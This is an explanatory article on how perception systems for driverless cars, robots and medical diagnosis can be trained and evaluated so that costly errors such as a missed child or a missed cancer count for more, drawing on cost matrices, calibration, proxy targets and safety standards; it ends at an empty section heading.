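# Teaching perception systems which distinctions matter for safe action

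## From sensor data to action

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into a description of a situation. In a driverless car, the data come from cameras and other sensors, and the description covers nearby vehicles, people and obstacles. In a hospital, the data may be an X-ray image, and the description may be the probability that the patient has cancer. A machine or a person then acts on the description. For example, the car may brake, or a doctor may order more tests.

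Engineers usually train perception systems to name things correctly. A system that names most things correctly can still act unsafely, because some errors are far more dangerous than others. A car that mistakes a van for a lorry will probably drive much the same, but one that mistakes a child for a plastic bag may kill the child. Researchers disagree about whether a perception system should learn categories (this is a bicycle) or consequences for action (this will be in our lane in two seconds). They also disagree about how training and decisions should account for the severity of different errors.

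### The chain from sensor to brake

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical driverless car as a sequence of modules, each passing its output to the next. The sensors come first. Cameras capture colour and texture, which the car needs for signs and traffic lights. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and gives the three-dimensional shape of things. Radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that safe driving at scale needs all three, whereas Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras.

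A detector searches the sensor data for objects and puts a box around each one. A classifier gives each box a label, such as "pedestrian" or "car", usually with a confidence score. Many networks do both jobs at once. A tracker links the boxes from one moment to the next, so that the system records one object with a position and a speed instead of a new object in every frame. A predictor forecasts where each object will go over the next few seconds. The planner uses these forecasts to choose the car's path, and a controller converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. An early mistake can affect many of the later steps. If the classifier labels a small shape at the roadside "plastic bag", the predictor may forecast that it will drift with the wind, and the planner will then choose a path without accounting for the possibility that it will run.

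The modules also pass on much less than they receive. Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that a detector typically outputs only a box and a class label, leaving out the surrounding scene. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) observed in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* that nearly every component of a robot produces probabilities, yet most forecasting methods used only the most likely values from earlier components.

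Five years later, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) found in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* that this was still true of most predictors. They compared two predictors with the same core design, only one of which used the probability of each class as input. On data that included those probabilities, they sampled five forecasts per object and measured how far the best one was from the true path. Over three seconds, this distance averaged 0.63 metres for the predictor with class probabilities and 0.72 metres for the other. The first predictor also generalised better in simulated driving, where the car's own actions changed what happened next. But the simulation data included no class uncertainty, so that result is weaker evidence for giving predictors class probabilities.

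Some developers have removed the handovers. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain with one neural network that turns camera images into control commands. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design between these two approaches. Waymo trains the system as a whole, but the system still outputs explicit objects and their attributes, which help separate software check each proposed path.

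### How a classifier learns

To train a classifier, people first label a large number of examples: this image shows a child, this one does not. The network takes in an image and outputs a number *v* between 0 and 1, its probability that the image shows a child. A loss function turns the gap between that number and the label into a penalty, and the training procedure adjusts the network in small steps to reduce the average penalty. A common choice is cross-entropy. With *y* = 1 for a child and *y* = 0 for anything else, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, write it as

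loss = *y* log(1/*v*) + (1 − *y*) log(1/(1 − *v*))

If the image shows a child, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.1 when the network outputs 0.9 and about 5.3 when it outputs 0.005 (using natural logarithms). Cross-entropy is what statisticians call a proper loss, meaning that the average loss is lowest when the output equals the true probability. If 5 of every 1,000 images that look alike show a child, the best output for all of them is 0.005, and outputs of 0 or 0.01 give a higher average loss.

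The cross-entropy formula does not account for the consequences of a mistake on the road. A network that sorts paper cups from plastic ones gets the same loss of 5.3 for an equally confident mistake. Engineers can give some errors more weight during training, but ordinary cross-entropy gives a missed child and a missed paper cup the same weight.

A hazard classifier can miss a hazard that is there (a false negative) or report one that is not (a false positive). Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, give the example of cancer, where a false negative can lead to the patient's death by delaying treatment. Accuracy, the share of correct labels, does not distinguish between the two errors. If one X-ray in 1,000 shows cancer, a classifier that calls every patient healthy is 99.9% accurate (Bishop, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, 2006) but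 misses every cancer.

### A bag or a child

Suppose a car's classifier gives a pale object in the lane ahead a 0.995 probability of being a plastic bag and a 0.005 probability of being a child. The car can brake or drive on. Braking for a bag has a penalty of 1, for the delay and the small risk that the car behind fails to stop. Driving into a child has a penalty of 1,000. Braking for a child and driving over a bag have no penalty. These figures are illustrative, and real ones are hard to set. A table that lists the penalty for each action in each true state is called a cost matrix.

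| | Bag (0.995) | Child (0.005) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Brake | 1 | 0 | 0.995 |

The expected loss of an action is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Driving on has an expected loss of 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, and braking has an expected loss of 0.995 × 1 = 0.995. The car should therefore brake, even though the object is almost certainly a bag. Over 1,000 such encounters, a car that always drove on would hit five children on average, for a total loss of 5,000, while always braking would mean stopping for 995 bags, for a total loss of 995.

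Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general rule for two classes. Write *c*ij for the cost of choosing *i* when *j* is true, with 1 for the hazard (and for acting as if it were present) and 0 for its absence. If the hazard has probability *p*, acting as if it were present is the better choice, or an equally good one, when

(1 − *p*) *c*10 + *p* *c*11 ≤ (1 − *p*) *c*00 + *p* *c*01

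Collecting the terms gives (1 − *p*)(*c*10 − *c*00) ≤ *p*(*c*01 − *c*11). Solving for *p* gives the decision threshold, the probability at which the best action changes:

*p*\* = (*c*10 − *c*00) / (*c*10 − *c*00 + *c*01 − *c*11)

For the bag and the child, *p*\* = 1 / (1 + 1,000) = 1/1001. The classifier's 0.005 is about five times that. Standard learning methods maximize accuracy, so they in effect use a threshold of 0.5, as Elkan notes. At that threshold, the car would keep driving unless a child was at least as likely as a bag.

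The formula works only if the cost matrix is reasonable. Elkan gives two conditions for this, *c*10 > *c*00 and *c*01 > *c*11, which mean that in each true state the wrong choice must have a higher cost than the right one. If braking for a bag had no higher cost than driving past it, while hitting a child still had a much higher cost than braking, the car should always brake and would need no classifier. In larger matrices too, an action is never needed if some alternative has an equal or lower cost in every state.

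Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. In the German credit dataset, a public set of loan applications, the cost matrix assigns a cost of 0 to refusing a customer who would have defaulted and 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid. A refusal leaves the bank with the same money in both cases, so the two entries should be equal. The bag-and-child table is open to a similar objection, because braking delays the car whatever lies in the road. If braking has a cost of 1 in both cases, the threshold moves from 1/1001 to 1/1000 and the car still brakes.

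Real vehicles can take more than two actions, but the rule is still to choose the one with the lowest expected cost. Suppose the car could also slow to walking pace, at a cost of 0.2 if the object is a bag and 20 if it is a child. Slowing would have an expected cost of 0.299, lower than braking or driving on, even though it is not the action that matches either label.

### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

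Elkan's rule needs calibrated probabilities, which match how often the event occurs. If a calibrated classifier gives a group of objects a 0.005 probability of being a child, about 5 in 1,000 of them are children. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a classifier that gave every object the average rate would be calibrated but couldn't tell one object from another.

Training with a proper loss encourages calibration but doesn't guarantee it, because real networks rarely reach the ideal minimum. Błasiok and colleagues proved that a predictor is close to calibrated exactly when no simple, smooth adjustment of its outputs would reduce the loss by much. Logistic regression can fail this test, as did an earlier generation of image classifiers, which were trained on small datasets. Newer image classifiers are often well calibrated.

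Object detectors have a poorer record. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) describes overconfidence as a known fault of neural-network detectors that can spread to tracking and planning. Calibration also often breaks down when conditions differ from the training data, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), though the detector's design matters. In tests reported in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), detectors from the fast YOLO family kept a low calibration error in both clear and bad weather, while the transformer-based DETR had the largest error of the designs compared. Engineers can correct the confidence scores afterwards, but this does not improve detection itself. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an experiment on foggy street scenes in which recalibration made the scores more reliable, but fog still made the detector worse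 at locating objects.

A threshold as low as 1/1001 is very sensitive to such errors. Suppose the true probability of a child is 0.005, but an overconfident classifier reports 0.0005. At the reported probability, the expected cost is 0.5 for driving on and 0.9995 for braking, so the car drives on, at a true expected cost of 5. The usual measure, expected calibration error, averages the gap between stated confidence and observed correctness over many predictions, so an error of 0.0045 in this probability would barely affect it. A detector can therefore score well on calibration and still be unfit for decisions about rare, severe hazards. If a classifier ranks cases correctly but its probabilities are wrong, engineers can instead search for the threshold that gives the lowest cost on labelled data, an approach that Ling and Sheng describe.

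### What a distinction is worth

The cost matrix also shows which distinctions a perception system needs to keep. A distinction matters when ignoring it raises the expected cost, and its value is the size of that increase. Decision analysts call this the value of information, the benefit of learning an uncertain fact before choosing. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* treats it as a measure of how important the uncertainty is to the decision.

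If the car cannot tell the bag from the child, its best action is to brake, with an expected loss of 0.995. If it could always tell them apart, it would drive on for bags and brake for children, with a loss of 0. The distinction is therefore worth 0.995 per encounter. Its value is the same if braking has a loss of 1 for both bags and children, because the expected loss then falls from 1 to 0.005.

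Perfect recognition sets an upper limit on the value of an extra sensor. Suppose a sensor correctly clears nine bags in ten and wrongly clears one child in a hundred, and the car brakes for everything else. Braking for the remaining bags adds 0.0995 to the expected loss and missing children adds 0.05, so the sensor reduces the expected loss by about 0.85. Missed children account for a third of the remaining loss, although they occur about once in 20,000 encounters.

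Suppose the object is a rock, and the classifier cannot tell granite from basalt. Driving into either has a cost of 50, and braking for either has a cost of 1. The car should brake either way, so knowing the type of rock does not reduce the cost, even if a classifier could learn to name it reliably. A distinction can be irrelevant to a choice even when the costs differ. If a table gave different costs for hitting a child and hitting an adult, braking would still be best for both, so telling them apart would not change the decision to brake. It could change how fast the car should pass people on the pavement, because a child is more likely to run into the road.

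The value of a distinction also depends on the probabilities. If the probability of a child is *p*, telling a bag from a child is worth the smaller of 1,000*p* and 1 − *p*. When *p* is 1 in 10,000, the distinction is worth 0.1, because the car would drive on without it and seldom be wrong. At even odds it is worth 0.5, because the car would brake anyway and be right half the time. The value peaks at just under 1 when *p* equals the braking threshold of 1/1001.

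### Categories or consequences

One proposal is to train the perception system to give good probabilities for each category and have the planner combine them with a cost matrix. The strongest reason for this is that costs change. Bishop points out that engineers can then revise the matrix and keep the classifier, whereas a system that maps inputs straight to decisions has to be retrained.

The other proposal is to teach the system the consequences directly, such as whether an object will enter the car's path, which actions the scene makes possible (its affordances), or which path the car should take. The strongest reason, given by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, is that perception modules may be optimised for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that handovers between modules discard information the sensors captured.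 A cost matrix applied afterwards cannot restore a distinction that the perception system has discarded.

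## Choosing which distinctions to teach

Whoever chooses a perception system's labels decides which differences it can report. Suppose a car's detector has four labels: "vehicle", "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "other object". The planner then receives the label "other object" for both plastic bags and concrete blocks. Suppose one in ten of these objects is a block, and that hitting a block has a loss of 50, driving over a bag has none, and braking always has a loss of 1. Driving on has an expected loss of 5, so the car should brake every time. With separate labels and perfect recognition, it would brake only for blocks, and the average loss would fall from 1 to 0.1. The missing label therefore adds at least 0.9 to the average loss per encounter, whatever loss matrix the planner uses.

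Ordinary training with cross-entropy penalises a network for confusing two labels, but doesn't reward it for telling apart two things that share one. Even if the network learns the difference internally, it has no output for it. Adding labels, however, makes more work for the people who label the examples.

Researchers have looked for better distinctions by training systems on outcomes instead of expert categories, by asking people which situations are alike, and by asking them what a machine can ignore.

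### Training on an outcome

An expert's categories reflect what experts have learned to look for. Radiologists, for example, grade knee osteoarthritis (the wearing down of the joint) on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed in white British populations in the 1950s. The grade predicts pain poorly, since many patients with low grades are in pain and others with clear damage have little or none. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The difference might come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage that shows on the X-ray but that the scale leaves out.

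In 2021 a research team looked for such damage by training a neural network on patients' own pain scores. The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* reports that the team trained the network on 25,049 observations of 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations of another 1,295 people. The network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists look for, so the team still used some expert categories.

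Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients', on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap to 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Adjusting for the network's prediction reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the prediction accounted for 43%. Some of the pain that the grade didn't explain therefore had visible signs in the knee. The choice of training patients mattered as well as the choice of training target. A network trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on mixed groups of the same size.

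This distinction could change treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to receive a knee replacement. The team simulated a rule that selected patients with severe pain and severe damage. Measuring damage with the network instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. The simulation could not show whether those patients would benefit from surgery, and the team could not tell which features of the X-ray the network relied on. The network also explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) trained similar models on more than 50,000 X-rays from the same long-running study. They note that causes inside and outside the knee both affect pain, which limits what any X-ray can predict.

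### When the outcome is the wrong one

Developers often cannot measure the outcome they care about, so they train on a proxy, a measurable quantity that they expect to correlate with it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial system that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the system predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the following year.

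Spending is an imperfect proxy for medical need. Sicker people generally need more care, but patients who have trouble getting care cost less. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less per year. A system that predicted spending accurately would therefore underestimate their needs, even though its inputs did not include race. The hospital automatically put patients forward for extra care if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

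The system predicted spending accurately for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, for instance, average spending was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A test of calibration against spending would have shown little wrong, because the problem was the choice of spending as the target.

Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect of that choice by training three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

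| What the model predicted | Share of all spending in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from spending to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, although the models' predictions were highly correlated. Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment but corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation of random enrolment among patients with similar scores.

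Later work has looked for ways to catch a bad proxy earlier. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that conventional validity checks would have approved spending as a target, because it is well measured and predictable. It proposes asking, before training, whether the proxy means the same thing for people with unequal access to care. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) offers a statistical check called AEquity, which compares candidate targets across groups. In the hospital case, AEquity identified the less biased target using only 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. But such a check can only compare the targets and groups that someone has thought to include.

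Pain scores come from patients themselves, so they avoid the distortion that an observer's impression or a billing system can introduce. They can still mislead if treatment has already reduced the pain, and treatment can distort other clinical outcomes in the same way. Driving has poor proxies too. A car trained to predict where human drivers brake hard would learn which hazards drivers notice, and it would give a low score to a cyclist whom drivers usually overlook. Collisions would be a more direct target, but severe ones are too rare to provide many examples of each hazard.

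### Asking which situations are alike

People can often tell that two situations are alike without being able to list the features they share. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used such judgements to teach a robot which features of its movements matter. In their example, a home robot is carrying a mug of coffee. Depending on the day, its owner may want the mug kept low, in case the robot drops it, or away from a laptop, in case the coffee spills. The mug's height and its distance from the laptop remain relevant even as the owner's preferences change.

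In each query, a person watches three movements of a robot arm and picks the two that are most alike. Suppose the person picks A and B, leaving C as the odd one out. A neural network converts each movement into a short list of numbers, called its representation, and *d*(A, B) is the squared distance between the lists for A and B. The training loss is

loss = max(*d*(A, B) − *d*(A, C) + *m*, 0) + max(*d*(B, A) − *d*(B, C) + *m*, 0)

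where *m* is a chosen margin. The loss falls to zero only when A and B are closer to each other than either is to C, by at least the margin. If *m* is 1, *d*(A, B) is 4 and *d*(A, C) is 2, the first term is 3. Training might then bring *d*(A, B) down to 1, which makes the term zero. Over many queries, movements that people consider alike end up close together, even if the arm took quite different routes.

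The robot then learns what a particular person wants. It shows the person pairs of movements, the person chooses the better one of each pair, and a second network learns to score movements from their representations. Because the similarity answers do not depend on any one preference, different people can share the same representation.

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method with simulated people, whose answers depended on four known features. In the harder simulation, these were the arm's height above the table, whether it held objects upright, and its distances from a laptop and from a person. After 1,000 queries, the representation predicted the four features better than the alternatives did and led to more accurate predictions of new preferences. After only 100 queries in that simulation, it predicted preferences no better than an untrained network. Networks that first learned from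 other people's preferences often did worse than untrained ones, perhaps because they had learned features that only happened to correlate with those preferences.

Ten people then answered 100 similarity queries each, in a version with only two relevant features, height and distance from the laptop. The resulting representation was about twice as good as an untrained network's at predicting those features. It also predicted preferences better on average, including for people whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of training. But the improvement was smaller than in simulation, and the researchers had told participants in advance which two features mattered. The network also received the exact positions of the robot and the objects, so the study did not test whether a camera system could learn the same distinctions.

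Some participants found it hard to weigh the two features against each other. A movement may match a second one in height and a third in distance from the laptop, and the person still has to choose a pair, so people can give inconsistent answers. If one person pairs A with B and another pairs A with C, the loss includes max(*d*(A, B) − *d*(A, C) + *m*, 0) and max(*d*(A, C) − *d*(A, B) + *m*, 0). These two terms add up to at least 2*m*, and to exactly 2*m* whenever the two distances differ by no more than the margin. Minimizing these terms therefore doesn't favor placing either B or C closer to A. Participants also reported that the flat view on the screen was misleading, because two movements could look similar from one angle and different from another.

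A hazard that people fail to foresee is a more serious problem than noise in their answers. Suppose two movements look alike, but in one the arm passes over a gas ring that is switched off. A person who does not imagine the ring being lit may pair the movements as similar, and training will then bring their representations closer together. More answers like this would strengthen the mistake. Similarity answers also do not record how harmful each difference is, so a harmless difference in height can count for as much as a dangerous one in distance.

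### Asking what caused a failure

People are poor at working out on their own which features a robot is responding to. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023), five people watched a simulated robot fail and tried to name the relevant features, but none did better than chance. The paper therefore introduces a way to show people a likely cause of the failure and ask whether it should matter.

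In one example, a household robot trained on ceramic and metal mugs crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner demonstrates the task once. Software then changes one feature of the scene after another and runs the robot's control network on each version until the robot's actions match the demonstration. It looks for the smallest change that works, which here might be making the mug ceramic. The owner sees the failed attempt beside the successful one and says whether the material should matter. If not, the software makes copies of the demonstration with mugs of every material and trains the robot on them, so that it learns to ignore the material.

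In a study with 20 people and three simulated environments, participants identified the cause of a failure significantly more often when they saw the edited version. Their better answers also made later training more efficient. When a feature mattered to the assigned task, participants correctly rejected the proposed change 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, the method could teach a robot to ignore something it needed to notice. The reported measures do not separate harmless mistakes of this kind from dangerous ones.

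One demonstration and one answer take far less effort than hundreds of similarity queries, but the method needs more preparation. Engineers must supply a list of features and software that can edit them realistically, and the search tries every possibility, which would be slow in a cluttered home. An owner can say that colour is irrelevant, but not that blue and green are interchangeable while red is a warning. The process also begins with a failure, which engineers can arrange safely in simulation, but only for the hazards they have included.

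### Describing the task in words

Describing the task takes even less effort. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to decide which parts of a scene a robot should see. Software first converts the image into a list of objects, with their colours and positions. The language model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, receives the instruction and labels each object type and colour as relevant or irrelevant. The software then sets every pixel to zero except those that show relevant objects. The robot learns from human or simulated demonstrations using this simplified image, so a change in the background cannot affect what it does.

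In simulated tasks, robots trained this way succeeded more often than robots that learned from the full image with the same number of demonstrations. They also coped better when objects changed colour or new ones appeared. Eighteen people listed the relevant features by hand and also checked and corrected the language model's list, with half doing each task first. Checking took significantly less time. A real four-legged robot learned to fetch fruit and throw away a drink after one demonstration of each task. Most of its failures occurred because the image-captioning software described an object badly, so the language model had the wrong list to choose from. A follow-up, *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), extends the method to account for users' preferences.

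In one obstacle test, the robot had to sweep a block across a table without touching a pan. The instructions for this and the other avoidance tasks named the obstacle, so the experiments did not show whether the language model would add a hazard that the user forgot to mention. If a lit candle stood beside the block and the model classified it as irrelevant, the software would remove the candle from the image, and the robot could not avoid it however well it had learned to sweep. Newer language models may be better at anticipating such hazards, but the researchers measured task success and users' time, not how often the method hides something dangerous. Some relevant features, such as the relative position of two objects, are also hard to put into a list.

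Peng and colleagues recommend that people review the list for high-stakes decisions, and suggest replacing the yes-or-no mask with a graded map that could mark areas to avoid. They also tested a more cautious version in which the robot receives the original image along with the simplified one. This version too handled changed colours and new objects better than ordinary learning from demonstrations. It keeps the candle in view, but the robot would still need to learn, from demonstrations or another source, to keep away from the flame.

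## Specifying the costs of different errors

The bag-and-child example assumed that hitting a child had 1,000 times the cost of braking for a bag. The designer of a real system needs some justification for its figure. Some designers ask people which trade-offs they would accept, while others rate the physical consequences of each hazard. Designers can also avoid choosing a figure by setting a limit on the dangerous error.

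### Turning a threshold into a price

A doctor may be unable to put a figure on the harm of a missed cancer, but can often say how likely cancer must be to justify a biopsy (removing tissue for testing). In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) used that probability to infer how the doctor weighs the two errors. If a doctor orders a biopsy when the risk is 10% or more, the odds of cancer at the threshold are 1 to 9, so the doctor accepts nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that this doctor in effect considers missing a high-grade cancer nine times worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. Elkan's formula gives the same result in reverse, since costs of 9 and 1 put the threshold at 1/(1 + 9). A threshold of 20% implies a ratio of 4, and one of 1%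 implies a ratio of 99.

Decision curve analysis uses this ratio as an exchange rate between the two kinds of result. For *n* patients and a threshold *p*\*,

net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *p*\* / (1 − *p*\*)

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg use a hypothetical study of men with a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. One man in ten has high-grade cancer, and a test catches 40% of these cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. Among 1,000 men, the test finds 40 cancers and leads to 90 unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09 × 1/9 = 0.03, equivalent to finding 30 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. Giving all 1,000 men a biopsy has a net benefit of 0.1 − 0.9 × 1/9 = 0, the same as doing no biopsies. The formula requires only the ratio of the costs of the two errors, which is an advantage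 because, as *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* points out, the costs themselves are unknown in most applications.

Evidence about how well a treatment works can supply part of the ratio. Suppose a drug reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the two harms are equally bad, the drug is worth taking when the risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug reduced the risk by a fifth instead, the threshold would be 5%. The same reasoning applies to braking. If a car is so close to a child that braking would prevent only half the harm, braking prevents 500 units of harm instead of 1,000, and the threshold probability for braking rises from 1/1001 to 1/501.

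A threshold should reflect how much worse a missed event is than an unnecessary precaution. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage*, a study of bleeding after tonsil surgery, evaluated thresholds from 5% to 20%, chosen partly because they were above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8–3.5%. But the bleeding rate does not measure how bad each error is. If the precaution is only closer observation, a doctor might be willing to observe 50 patients unnecessarily for each bleed caught, which implies a threshold of about 2%.

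### When one cost per label is too coarse

A cost matrix with one entry for a missed child assigns the same cost wherever the child is. Suppose that braking when there is no child has a cost of 1, and that driving on has a cost of 1,000 if a child is in the lane but 5 if the child is on the pavement, because one such child in 200 steps out. If one child in 20 is in the lane, the average cost of a miss is about 55, and a car using that average would brake whenever the probability that an object is a child exceeds 1.8%. This threshold is too high for objects in the lane, where it should be about 0.1%, and too low for objects on the pavement, where it should be about 17%.

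Separate labels for the lane and the pavement would help, but the cost of an error also depends on the child's distance and direction and the car's speed. Designers can instead calculate a cost for each case. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) gives the example of fraud detection, where missing a fraudulent payment costs the amount of the payment and investigating a legitimate one costs a fixed amount.

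Most errors have no such price, so Kang and Mussmann propose setting costs by how much the people who label the examples disagree. If *a* people vote yes and *b* vote no, the cost of a wrong label is the absolute value of log((*a* + 1)/(*b* + 1)). Ten unanimous votes give a cost of 2.40, and a 6–4 split gives 0.34, so an error on the unanimous example counts about seven times as much. Their measure, normalized excess cost, divides the total cost of the errors by the total cost of all the examples. On these two examples, a classifier that gets only the split one wrong has an error rate of 50% but a normalized excess cost of 12%.

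They calculated both measures for standard classifiers on four datasets. Only two of the datasets had votes from several people, so the error costs for the other two had to come from other sources.

| Data | Source of the cost | Error rate | Normalized excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million online comments, toxic or not | Votes | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| 8,040 images of turkeys, injured or not | Votes | 6.7% | 4.2% |
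| 7,455 health records, high blood pressure or not | Distance from a reading of 130 | 21.7% | 14.8% |
| 9,956 plant photographs, wild or cultivated | A language model's confidence rating | 11.7% | 10.4% |

The lower figures in the last column mean that errors fell disproportionately on borderline cases. The plant result is the least informative. The correlation between costs from a language model and costs from human votes was only 0.09 for comments and 0.25 for turkeys. The new measure ranked classifiers in nearly the same order as the ordinary error rate did, and using the costs in training brought no consistent improvement.

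For safety, the main weakness is that disagreement measures ambiguity instead of harm. If ten people split 6–4 on whether a shape behind a parked car is a child, missing the child has a cost of 0.34. If all ten agree that another object is a traffic cone, mislabelling the cone has a cost of 2.40. The formula also gives a missed hazard and a false alarm the same cost when the votes are evenly split. Kang and Mussmann acknowledge that agreement may not reflect importance, and say that designers can use external costs, such as legal liability, where these exist. They also warn that cases may look ambiguous because the annotators do not include people from the affected groups.

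### Rating hazards in cars

The car industry has a standard method for rating physical harm. ISO 26262, the international standard on the functional safety of road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (an extremely unlikely driving situation) to E4 (a common one).
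- Controllability runs from C0 (people can generally avoid the harm) to C3 (they usually cannot).

A table in the standard converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test the system. For ratings of 1 or more, this amounts to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while lower totals need only ordinary quality management. An engineer might rate unintended hard braking on a motorway S3, E4 and C2, which totals 9 and gives level C.

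The severity, exposure and controllability ratings can help an engineer fill in a cost matrix, but the levels derived from them are not costs. The standard does not define level D as twice as bad as level B. Severity affects the cost of a collision, and controllability affects the chance that someone prevents it. Exposure belongs with the probabilities. An engineer who lowers the cost of hitting a child because children rarely stand in motorway lanes counts that rarity twice, since the classifier's probability should already reflect it. In a driverless car, controllability depends only on other people's ability to avoid the harm, because there is no driver to take over.

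A perception system can be dangerous even when its camera and neural network work as designed. It may, for example, label a child in an unusual costume as a bag. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise from the limits of a design or from foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger these hazards, such as low sun, and test for dangerous situations that nobody has identified yet. The standard does not set one acceptable level of risk for every vehicle, so developers must choose and justify their own criteria.

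### Setting a limit on misses

Some harms are hard to price at all. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, gives anxiety and pain as examples from medical screening. Clinicians may instead require a test to catch a fixed share of cancers, such as 95%, and then look for the test with the fewest false alarms. Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification. For a hazard detector, the aim is to

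minimise the false-positive rate, subject to a false-negative rate of at most *α*

A threshold chosen to miss 5% of the hazards in a sample may miss more than 5% of new ones. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated datasets. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%.

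Their solution is to keep *n* hazards out of training and use them to set the threshold. The classifier gives each one a score for how safe it looks, and the engineer sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The system then treats a new object as safe only if its score is above the *k*-th score on the list. The probability that the true miss rate exceeds *α* is at most

*v*(*k*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) (1 − *α*)^*j* *α*^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

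where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*. The engineer picks the smallest *k* that brings *v*(*k*) down to an acceptable level, *δ*.

The strictest choice is *k* = *n*, which lets none of the held-back hazards pass as safe. Then *v*(*n*) = (1 − *α*)^*n*, so a small sample may be unable to support the limit. Being 95% sure that the miss rate is at most 5% takes at least 59 hazards, and lowering the limit to 0.1% raises that minimum to 2,995. Tong and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, using 6,365 observations of which only 60 preceded a killing. Only 30 of those 60 were available for setting the threshold, which is too few to support a limit below about 7% at 90% confidence, however good the classifier is.

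The guarantee requires held-back cases that are independent and resemble those the system will encounter. Huang found that classifiers miss their target on average when they use the same data for training and for setting the threshold, and proposed a correction that needs no separate sample. According to *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), incorrect labels can make the standard method too conservative, causing unnecessary false alarms.

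A limit on missed cases also implies how many false alarms are acceptable to catch one more case. If a clinic must use a threshold of 2% to catch 95% of cancers, and its probabilities are calibrated, then it accepts 49 unnecessary biopsies to find one more cancer. If the disease becomes rarer, the same limit will imply more unnecessary biopsies for each additional cancer found. The ratio is therefore worth calculating to check whether anyone would defend it.

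### Limiting the average loss

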